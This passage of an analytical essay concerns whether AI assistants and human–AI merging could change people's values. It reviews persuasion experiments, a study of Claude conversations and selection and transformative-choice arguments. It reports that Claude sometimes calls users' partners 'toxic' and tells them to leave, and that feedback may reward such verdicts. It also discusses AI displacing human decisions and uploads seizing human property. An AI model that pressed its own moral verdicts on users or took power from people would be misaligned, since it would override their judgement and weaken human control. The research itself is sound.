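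Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is striking that a single short conversation with the AI still had a detectable effect, though the researchers had registered plans in advance only for the main experiments, not for this follow-up.

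The fourth experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control conversation, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

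A donation shows a preference, although £1 is a very small stake, but it need not reflect a new value. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve, so people who already cared about children's welfare may have given more because they now believed the money would help. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. A change in moral stance is closer to a change in values, but a person can accept advice on one moral question without adopting a new standard for judging others.

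### Moral judgements handed to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use, where nobody had told the assistant to push a view. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers list Anthropic, which makes Claude, as their affiliation. They define values as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and exclude shallow preferences.

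The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone away from the truth or from their own values. They mainly rated the potential for this to happen, because transcripts rarely show a person's values. They also counted conversations with signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Category | What it covers | Severe potential (share of conversations) | Signs that it happened |
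|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate or greater potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In the conversations that the researchers flagged for value judgements, users typically asked questions like "am I wrong" about a partner or relative. Claude might call the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and tell the user to leave, and users rarely pushed back. Philosophers who favour AI moral advisers have proposed something different. Erler and Müller describe one proposal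 for an AI that reasons from the user's own stated values, and another for an AI that asks Socratic questions to make the user think harder.

People can let an AI assistant make a judgement for them without changing their values. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend's behaviour is acceptable may value respect as much as ever and want help recognising when it is missing. If she asks about every quarrel for years, she might adopt Claude's idea of what respect requires, but no one could tell that from a single conversation.

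The finding that no value judgements had actually gone wrong offers limited reassurance, because the researchers could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Users whose values had completely changed would have no regrets, since the change would seem right by their new standards. The method is better at detecting people who acted against values they still held, such as some users who sent messages Claude had written for them, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

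Claude models also did the rating. A smaller model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. With only four levels, this test is lenient, since it accepts a rating of "severe" where a person chose "moderate". When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a few false alarms per ten thousand conversations could seriously inflate the estimate.

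The model was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also wrongly flagged users who made Claude address them as "Master". The first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations in testing, so the rates could be too low, and Sharma and colleagues caution against reading the rates as precise. A Claude model may also apply the same standard of good advice as Claude, and so miss some of the cases that matter.

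The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least moderate potential rose over the year, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Companies use such feedback in training, so an assistant could learn to give verdicts because people like receiving them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. Someone who has thought about it and wants to defer would be expressing their values by letting an assistant decide.

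### Whether users grow more alike

Some evidence suggests that assistants make writing more uniform. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more standard phrases. Naaman told Science News that AI can homogenise "our thoughts" as well as our words, but the reported results of his team's experiments are average shifts in opinion, which don't show that people's opinions became more alike. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before. For opinions to converge, the people furthest from the assistant's position have to move the most.

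Two findings suggest that this can happen. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially relatively opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those relatively favourable. Part of that gap may exist because people who already agreed had less room to move. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a simpler test, in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw an AI's answer. They switched in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed and almost never where it agreed. Such switching makes people's answers more alike if they all see the same AI answer, though the test involved judgements about faces, not about what is worth wanting.

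Convergence also depends on people using assistants that lean the same way. The two assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested pushed their users' opinions apart. A country whose citizens chose between assistants with opposite politics could become more divided, even if each assistant made its own users more alike.

### Inferring a lasting change across a society

The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, but many people talk to an assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues identify the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work. If each conversation has a small lasting effect in the same direction, the total could become large. If later conversations only renew an effect that fades, the total would level off, and it might disappear in people who stopped using the assistant.

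To tell these apart, researchers would have to question people about their values before they started using an assistant and for years afterwards, as with implants, but they could assign the assistant at random. They would also have to test people without the assistant. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a short version of this design. People did a mock medical diagnosis task first with an AI's skewed recommendations and then alone, to see whether they would keep making its mistakes. This is similar to switching off a patient's stimulator, except that no symptoms of an illness return to confuse the result.

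Even a long trial of this kind would measure effects on individuals. People who never use an assistant still read what others write with one, so the comparison group would absorb some of the influence. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing whole schools or towns, if they could find enough where assistants were still rare. They would also need to know what the assistants had displaced. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an assistant might leave people better informed than they would otherwise be. Surveys showing that values changed as assistants spread would not establish that assistants caused the change, because values also change for other reasons, and companies may adapt their assistants to what the public already wants.

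## Which values would spread under competition

Values can also spread because the people who hold them have more children, make more copies of themselves or gather more wealth than others. Nobody can yet observe this among hybrids, so the evidence consists of models and arguments, whose reliability depends on their assumptions.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's good record so far means people can trust it to continue in desirable directions. Evolution did produce minds, language and reason from primitive life, but this may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone could wonder about its origins. Everyone who did wonder would live on the other 0.1%, where the record would look like steady progress. People on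 Earth would therefore find a record like theirs whether such progress was likely or very unlikely. Even if it was nearly inevitable, the conditions that made it so may not last.

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads who copy themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that conform to a common standard work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload stops doing its own sums and rents a specialist module, then does the same for language, and finally hires an "executive-module" to read its goals and run its life. Uploads who insist on doing all this themselves lose ground to those who outsource it. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans unless that leaves "nobody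 there to benefit".

This outcome is not certain even if the outsourcing happens. Bostrom allows that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module may have to fit the language module it works with. He also does not show that a network of rented modules would lack experiences. He argues only that nobody has good reason to be confident about either point.

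In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing most of what makes life good. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not hinder them much. Future conditions might instead favour workers who do nothing but repetitive labour.

People today can afford pleasures partly because they don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate sperm as often as he could. Average incomes rose over the past two centuries because the economy grew faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days. Unless something limited copying, the population would outgrow the economy until average income fell close to subsistence. An upload who spent money on dancing would then make fewer copies than one who did not.

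Bostrom doubts that dancing would survive as a way to advertise useful qualities, in the way a peacock's tail advertises health. Many such displays attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also hire auditors to certify their abilities, much as a bank relies on a customer's financial statements rather than an expensive watch. And some extravagant displays have little value in themselves. For example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

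Both scenarios require variation, inheritance and competition. Some minds must be willing to copy themselves and give up leisure, their copies must share that willingness, and the willing must keep growing faster than the rest. Bostrom also has to assume that consciousness and play make a mind less efficient. If a conscious, playful mind can do the same work as efficiently as an unconscious module, competition will not remove it. He says there is no strong reason to believe or doubt that selection runs in the bad direction, so his conclusions describe what would follow if it did.

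### An example with two growth rates

Suppose type A makes up 99% of a population and grows by 2% a year, while type B makes up 1% and grows by 5%. Type A's members like music and long dinners, while type B's members put everything they earn into producing more of their own kind. The ratio of B to A starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.05/1.02, or about 1.029, every year. The types are equal in number after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05/1.02) ≈ 159 years, and B makes up 99% of the population after about 317. The share of the population that likes long dinners falls from 99% to 1% over that time without any individual changing their mind.

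Type A's numbers have grown more than 500-fold, even though its share has collapsed. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because B uses resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who only wants music to continue somewhere might be content, at least until resources run short and B can grow only by taking A's.

Small changes in the growth rates have a large effect on the result. The table is based on the assumption that growth depends on resources and that taxes therefore slow it.

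| Change to the example | A and B are equal after | B reaches 99% after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 159 years | 317 years |
| A tax takes two-fifths of B's growth, leaving 3% | 471 years | 942 years |
| A tax takes three-fifths of B's growth, leaving 2% | never | never |
| B pays 1.5% of its resources to A each year | B approaches half but never passes it | never |
| B consists of uploads who double every week | less than 7 weeks | about 13 weeks |

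A law that capped every group's growth at 2% a year would freeze the groups' shares at their levels when the law took effect. B would stay at 1% if the law took effect at the start, but at half if legislators waited 159 years.

Whether values are inherited matters just as much. If 3% of type B's members took up long dinners and joined type A each year, B would grow by only 1.85% a year and never catch up. Such gradual switching is quite plausible among humans, whose children often reject their parents' way of life, but much less plausible among exact copies.

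To grow as fast as type B, ordinary couples would need between eight and nine surviving children each, assuming 30-year generations. Bostrom cites the Hutterites as a real case, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women average nine children. Few groups have nearly that many, so selection among biological humans would usually take much longer than in the example.

### Why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton would do

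One way to protect type A would be to stop type B from arising. Uploads could prevent random copying errors by checking each copy against the original. But new combinations of modules, new abilities and ordinary learning could all produce minds that care only about expansion. Bostrom also thinks some people alive now would already choose to copy themselves without limit. To rule out type B, a society would have to ban nearly all experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

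He prefers to change which types do best. A government could do this by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the minds he calls "eudaemonic", which remain conscious and keep their interests. Businesses would still outsource the tasks where doing so helped most. Leaving this to individuals would probably not work, because more productive types might steal from the others or bend the law in their own favour, the values of the original population might drift, and each person who wanted eudaemonic minds to survive could leave the expense to somebody else.

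A single country could adopt these taxes, but it would grow more slowly than rivals without them, and selection would begin again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no rivals.

His definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance and even a moral code that everyone enforces. "Only a singleton" therefore means little more than "only an arrangement that binds every serious competitor". This makes the conclusion easier to accept but less useful as a guide to what anyone should build.

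The argument's weakest step is the inference from slower growth to eventual defeat. A country that gives its citizens long holidays can survive beside a harder-working neighbour if it can defend what it has. Bostrom describes a war in which some eudaemonic minds join the winning side in return for permanent guarantees, though he regards this as a destructive and risky way to arrive at a singleton. His better argument is that the fastest-growing powers would be the first to reach resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent global tyranny, and whether one could be legitimate is a separate question.

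### Hanson's economy of copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson describes a world of competing uploads, or "ems", in much more detail in *The Age of Em*, which the economist Bryan Caplan debates with him in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*. In Hanson's picture, most uploads descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. They do almost all the work, earn wages near subsistence, and think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. The world economy doubles every month or faster. Biological humans could own most of this economy for a while and live like wealthy retirees.

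Much of the selection would happen before any copies competed, when employers decided whom to copy. If they chose a few hundred people for their productivity, those people's religious beliefs, politics and sense of humour would spread too, even if none of these made anyone a better worker. Poverty could also change values without selection. Hanson cites studies that link nations' cultures to their wealth, and writes that subsistence farmers tend to have values more like those of poor or conservative people today.

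Caplan asks why owners would not torture uploads into working harder. Hanson answers that slaves have rarely been known for their productivity and that pain does not motivate the most productive people alive. Caplan replies that those people can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not and worked "like dogs". He adds that owners would know very accurately what each copy could do, so they would waste few punishments. This disagreement affects which values would spread, because if threats worked well, employers would have less reason to select people who love their work.

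Caplan also doubts that the human retirees would be safe. He calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be around 40%. Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan treats each generation's chance as independent, which would be wrong if uploads' institutions or values consistently made seizing human property unthinkable.

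Caplan's sharpest criticism is of the growth forecast. He expects zoning, regulation and scarce materials to slow growth, and he thinks the chance of monthly doubling is less than one in a million even if uploads arrive. Hanson points out that growth rates jumped when farming replaced foraging and again with industry. Caplan seems right that such an extraordinary forecast needs more support than two earlier jumps. But values can shift without fast growth, because selection depends on the difference between the types' growth rates. If type A did not grow and type B grew by 3% a year, B would catch up with A after about 155 years, almost the same time as in the earlier example.

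### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Phoenix compares merging with AI to the origin of complex cells. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg made a similar but more careful argument in *PNAS* in 2025, that humans and AI could come to form a single evolutionary individual. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces their opening paragraphs, which describe a worldwide AI that advises people, learns from them and comes to shape them.

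An evolutionary individual is something that varies, reproduces and passes its traits to its offspring, so that selection acts on it as a whole. A bee colony is one example. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a human society doesn't qualify because it doesn't leave daughter societies that resemble it. He thinks a person paired with an AI device could qualify if a simple law required everyone to carry a device and parents to pass its contents to their children's devices. Pairs would then differ from one another, reproduce and resemble their parents.

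Rainey supports the general idea with an experiment on bacteria. His colleagues put equal numbers of red and green cells into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mix, both colours survived. The red cells, which correspond to type A, lasted because the experimenters kept selecting communities that contained them. This illustrates how imposed rules can protect a slower-growing type, but it is not evidence that any government could run such a scheme for people.

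Present AI systems do not meet the conditions. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes them as having "persistence without descent" because developers retrain and update them, but they do not produce offspring. He thinks they might come to meet the conditions through companies. If a firm stored its routines and decisions in an AI system, people could copy that system into new firms, which would resemble the first. Competition among such firms would probably favour employees who complied with the AI, so obedience would spread.

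Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a merger need not end up in charge, so humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" and notes that earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a more stable whole can still be bad for its parts, and people can be harmed in ways that mitochondria presumably can't.

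Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict when such a transition would be adaptive. Even a successful transition might not create a new mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to be a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one. A composite without that organisation could spread through a population without wanting anything.

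### Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

Institutions could also drift away from what people want without any copying or inherited devices. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes their argument that AI replaces human labour and then human economic decisions, AI-generated content changes culture, and governments come to run on AI with little democratic participation. This doesn't require a machine to seize power. A firm that keeps people in every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both would rather keep people involved.

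Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a society is unlikely to become powerless without serious conflict. In the growth example, voters might notice type B at 10% and demand a tax. Jedlička is surely right to expect resistance, but resistance in one country may only move business to another. His own example, military technology, is not very reassuring. He follows the historian Roland in arguing that an invention gives people an option and they decide whether to use it, but he also describes how the atomic bomb's success helped create a lasting alliance between the armed forces and industry.

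Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because humans are selfish and often incompetent, and aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want, might govern better. It also gives one person's guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. He imagines small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. Cleverer diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find new ways to threaten one another. He says he isn't certain, and that the answer depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

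Which values spread may also depend on whether AI systems have legal rights. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, among other things, that societies will not give highly productive AI systems strong rights until they can trust those systems. A co-author of the paper expects this to be the first of the critic's assumptions to fail. AI systems that could own property could accumulate it as type B does. Otherwise, the profits would still go to human owners, though there might be few of them.

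### Whether selection is a fair model for designed minds

In biology, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and offspring do not generally inherit what their parents learned. Neither has to hold for designed minds. Developers make changes on purpose, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes research suggesting that AI systems could pass learned improvements on to later versions. These differences would mostly make selection faster. The arithmetic of types A and B still applies, because it works for anything that copies itself or gets copied at different rates, with or without genes.

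Deliberate choice makes a bigger difference. Dog breeding is a closer comparison than life in the wild. Breeders keep producing pugs for their looks, although a pug would do badly in a forest. Developers will likewise make more assistants that are funny and kind if customers want them. But a developer that puts kindness first may lose to a competitor that puts output first, so human choice protects what people value only if the people choosing can withstand the competition.

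Unlike animals, designed minds could also foresee selection and might agree to limit it in time. Bostrom notes that foresight can have the opposite effect too, since a society that expects to fall behind may give up its leisure before anyone overtakes it.

A mind that foresees the contest could also behave like type B while keeping type A's values. Suppose an upload loves music and realises that it will lose everything unless it works without a break for fifty years. It might do the work so that it could play music afterwards. Competition selects minds by what they do, so it would not favour an upload that cared only about expansion over this one. Bostrom briefly mentions the possibility that eudaemonic minds survive by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". Whether that is much better than losing those inclinations depends on whether the contest ever ends.

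The selection model fits best where many independent groups can copy minds freely for a long time, and less well where a few organisations decide which minds exist. Jedlička says the seven largest American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. For now, then, the values that spread through AI depend heavily on what those companies choose to build and how much pressure they feel to compete.

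## How to judge a change in one's own values

If merging changed what people cared about, they would judge the change by different standards before and after it. Suppose a woman values her friends above everything. She merges, comes to care more about mathematics, lets the friendships lapse and is glad she merged. Her earlier self would have been appalled. Both may reason correctly from their own values, so it isn't obvious whose judgement should count.

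### The nobleman who did not trust his later self

Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit suggests that she might feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it.

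Most people's sympathy for the wife probably depends on what the young man valued. Suppose a different young landowner despises the peasants, fears that he will soften with age, and signs a document that stops him from ever giving them anything. If he does become kinder, few people would want his wife to hold him to the document. So those who side with the young socialist do so because they think his early ideals were better, by some standard of their own, and not because they think a person's earlier values should always prevail.

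Someone about to merge could make a similar arrangement, for example by instructing a clinic to switch off her implant if she ever stops caring about her children. If she later protests that she has outgrown such attachments, the clinic's staff will face the same choice as the nobleman's wife.

A standard that bound everyone, whatever they valued, would settle these cases. The futurist Ted Chu proposes something like this. He thinks humanity's purpose is to advance the evolution of the cosmos by creating new kinds of intelligent beings, and that human happiness matters only as a means to this. The philosopher Russell Blackford doubts that such a purpose exists. In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), he also asks why anyone would be obliged to serve it if it had no connection to anything they already cared about. If he is right, people have to start from their present values, at least when they make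 the choice.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In an ordinary choice, a person can estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this method fails for some choices. As Blackford explains her view, a transformative experience gives people knowledge that they can get only by undergoing it, and it also changes the standards by which they evaluate it. Because they lack that knowledge beforehand, they can't say how good the experience would be for them. Even if they could preview it perfectly, their standards would still change, so Paul asks which preferences should matter most: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

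Blackford points out that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will come to care about different things. He thinks they can make these choices because their present values already include some openness to change. A child who wants to grow up expects to acquire an adult's priorities, and she can get a rough idea of them by watching adults.

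Blackford uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure to explain why radical enhancement is harder to judge. A medical student aspires to a way of life that she has seen other people lead. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure and has only a vague idea of what she hopes to become. The first people to merge deeply would be adventurers because they would have no role models. That gives them a reason to hesitate, but one that would weaken as more people merged and others saw how they lived.

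When a whole society's values change, Blackford suggests, people may later be glad that their ancestors could not foresee the change. If earlier generations had known that many sexual taboos would lose their force, they might have prevented it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to freeze present values, but people's approval of past changes is limited evidence that the changes were good, because the changes partly shaped that approval. People in a society that had become crueller might approve of its changes just as much.

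### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to show how people's preferences can adjust to what is available without their choosing it. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. If people merged with machines because employers left them little choice, and then said they liked it, their contentment might reflect an adaptive preference.

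The same suspicion applies to people who say they are happy to remain as they are. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. When later asked whether living that long would be worth watching their diet, exercising, and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes. More people accepted the second offer even though it was less attractive. Bostrom suspects that people treated the first question as an idle game and gave the answer their culture approves of, while the second felt more like a practical choice. Some of them may also have accepted a short life because they had no alternative.

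A preference that shifts after a change in circumstances can reflect learning rather than distortion. Many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom considers the people who have become paraplegic better judges because they know what such a life is like. They have learned, among other things, that people adapt, which others fail to foresee. One way to distinguish learning from sour grapes, where people devalue something because they can't have it, is to ask what would happen if the lost option returned. If the fox in the fable wanted the grapes again as soon as he found a ladder, he hadn't learned anything about their taste.

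Paraplegia is an imperfect model for merging with machines. A spinal injury leaves the brain intact, so a person who reports afterward that life is good is judging with the same faculties as before. An implant that acted on mood or reward could change both a person's life and how they judge it.

### Bostrom's case from present values

Bostrom, whose warnings about competition among uploads appear earlier, also thinks that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. He defines a posthuman as a being with a much longer healthy life, or much greater intellectual or emotional capacities, than any present human could attain without new technology. He argues that people's values may already include some posthuman goods, and he doesn't ask them to give up their values for a posthuman's.

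The argument relies on a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. As Bostrom (2005) states it in *Transhumanist Values*, something is one of a person's values exactly when she would want to want it if she were "perfectly acquainted" with it and had thought about it as clearly as she could. Nobody is perfectly acquainted with everything, so people can have values they know nothing about. For example, if a man who has heard only pop songs would love Bach's Mass in B minor if he understood it, then on Lewis's theory the Mass is already one of his musical values. Bostrom extends this to experiences that no human brain can have. If people would want to want those experiences if they were fully acquainted with them, the experiences are human values now, even though only posthumans could enjoy them.

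Lewis's theory shows only that such values are possible. Bostrom argues that they are also plausible. He points out that people with unusual gifts, such as musicians, seem at least as eager as others to improve their abilities further, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He thinks it would be odd if every improvement within the human range were worth having but none beyond it were. He also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley and hears from a sage who has climbed the ridge that plains, forests and a sea lie beyond it. The tribe would be wise to suppose that so large a territory holds something of great value, even if nobody can yet say what.

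The comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that people who become posthuman may acquire new standards on the way. The villagers can still judge the forest's timber by the standards they had at home. In Bostrom's picture of the early stages, a man stops spending his weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new ones with whom he can discuss things that "now seem" more significant. Bostrom says the man's life has improved "by any reasonable criteria". The old friends might reasonably disagree, and so might the man before he began, if he cared most about loyalty.

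### Vaccari's criticism and Agar's dog

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari argues that posthuman life cannot be a reason for anything, because nobody knows what it would be, and "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He grants that people can choose things they have never experienced. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can decide to do it because it is fairly safe, looks like fun and involves flying, which she enjoys. She can state those reasons beforehand. Bostrom's hidden values offer no such reasons, because they are the ones that people can't yet grasp.

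Vaccari adds that no one could calculate the outcome, because posthumanity would result from countless separate decisions by people with different ideas of improvement. Someone who says yes to it therefore does not know what they are agreeing to. He also argues that greater capacities do not guarantee better lives. He borrows the example of Cynthia, whose great gift for empathy could have made her a kind social worker but instead helps her sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retired people.

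Bostrom has an answer to the case of Cynthia, since he claims only that greater capacities normally improve a life, as health and money do, although a rich man may be murdered for his money. His answer to the charge of incalculability is weaker. He says that people can make out "some of the nearer shores of posthumanity", such as a longer healthy life or a better memory. That is enough to justify small steps towards them, but not a commitment to more distant changes. Vaccari acknowledges that his own principle applies to both sides. If nobody can know what posthumans would be like, a vague dread of them is no better a reason to refuse the change than a vague hope is to accept it.

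Vaccari reports a more damaging objection from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Posthumans with a very keen sense of smell might find the scent of dog excrement a fine pleasure, but that does not mean that people today already value that scent, or that parents have a reason to alter their children to enjoy it.

Agar's example shows that the phrase "perfectly acquainted" is ambiguous. The man comes to love the Mass in B minor by listening and learning, with the ears and brain he already has. To enjoy the dog's leavings, he would need a different nose and perhaps a different reward system. If becoming acquainted with something can include any alteration to the person, then almost anything counts as one of everyone's present values, because some alteration would make them want it. Bostrom therefore needs a way to distinguish changes that reveal what a person was already disposed to value from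 changes that create a new disposition, and Lewis's formula, as Bostrom states it, doesn't provide one.

Bostrom could reply that growing up involves similar changes. Young children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and won't until their brain chemistry changes. In his letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, he writes that the opportunity to become posthuman can be good for people in much the way that the opportunity to mature is good for an infant. But an infant has few settled values to lose, while adults who merged would give up standards by which they had already built their lives. The comparison therefore works better for a teenager than for a fifty-year-old woman with a marriage and a cause.

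### Agar's view that values belong to a kind of being

Agar defends "species-relativism", the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human limits, but accepts improvements within or close to those limits. *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that his reasons are both moral and prudential. His objection to creating post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than people, is moral, whereas species-relativism mainly concerns what is good for the person who would change.

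Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs an argument against radical enhancement. The premises are that people should promote or honour their own values, and that radical enhancement may create beings of another species whose lives may lack value by human standards. The conclusion is that people should not pursue radical enhancement.

The conclusion requires more than these premises, because a policy that may have a bad result may also have a very good one. Agar adds the precautionary principle, under which even a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify avoiding an action. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this principle is only a template until someone specifies which harms count, how strong the evidence of a link must be, and what remedy follows. The principle also needs to cover the harm of doing nothing. Bostrom, quoted by Vaccari,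 observes that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hopes for.

Agar's objection to becoming posthuman rests on his particular values, not on a claim that humans are better. He writes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that "there's nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", and that he would say the same of being a chimpanzee. This makes his position harder to refute, since listing the benefits of posthuman life doesn't answer it. It also limits his argument, which he concedes doesn't apply to children born into a posthuman society, since they would have no human values of their own to lose.

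Blackford doubts that the boundary between species helps much in judging such changes. Agar uses the biologists' definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. People who stopped ageing might still be able to have children with people who aged, and would then count as human. Yet Agar's main worries about them would remain, including the worry that they might lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. The definition is just as unhelpful for hybrids of humans and machines, because an implant could transform everything a woman cared about without affecting her fertility. Her new values would still be those of a *Homo sapiens*.

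Blackford also finds few values that all humans share beyond a basic concern for survival, family and some degree of cooperation, and the shared values need not include remaining human. People in many societies resent ageing and forgetfulness, and that resentment is a human value too. Without its appeal to the human species, Agar's case is reduced to the problem of transformative change, in which a person may give up things she rightly values and then not miss them because she has changed.

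Bostrom sorts such losses by whether the thing lost mattered only because of a human need. Humans have good reason to sleep, but only because they need to, so this is no reason to refuse to become a being that doesn't need sleep. As an example of a commitment that isn't conditional in this way, he imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that he would never act against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs, even if it made him healthier and wiser. But he regards this as a special case and thinks most people could keep their commitments, or even fulfil them better, with greater capacities.

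It is partly an empirical question whether Mr Bloggs is so unusual. Few wives have a settled view on posthumanity, but many people want to go on loving particular people for as long as they live, and would not accept a future in which they had stopped, even if stopping were painless. The nobleman felt the same way about his ideals. Nobody can say how many such commitments a merger would break until we know what the machinery does.

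### Weighing a present self against a merged one

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give weight to both their present values and the values they would have after the change. Each self scores the options, and the person deciding takes a weighted average of the scores. Suppose both selves score staying unmerged at 60, while the present self scores merging at 20 and the merged self scores it at 90. The present self's scores get weight w, between 0 and 1, and the merged self's get 1 − w.

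- Staying scores 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60.
- Merging scores 20w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 70w.

Merging wins if 90 − 70w is greater than 60, which means w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Merging scores 55 and loses with equal weights (w = 0.5), but it scores 62 and wins if w is 0.4.

The method makes clear what people disagree about, but not how much weight to give each self. If weight depends on how long each self will last, a person who expects one more year as she is and sixty as a hybrid should almost always merge. If it depends on how closely a self resembles the one now choosing, she should refuse any drastic change that she now dislikes. Consulting the merged self at all is also odd, because if she does not merge, that self will never exist to regret her choice.

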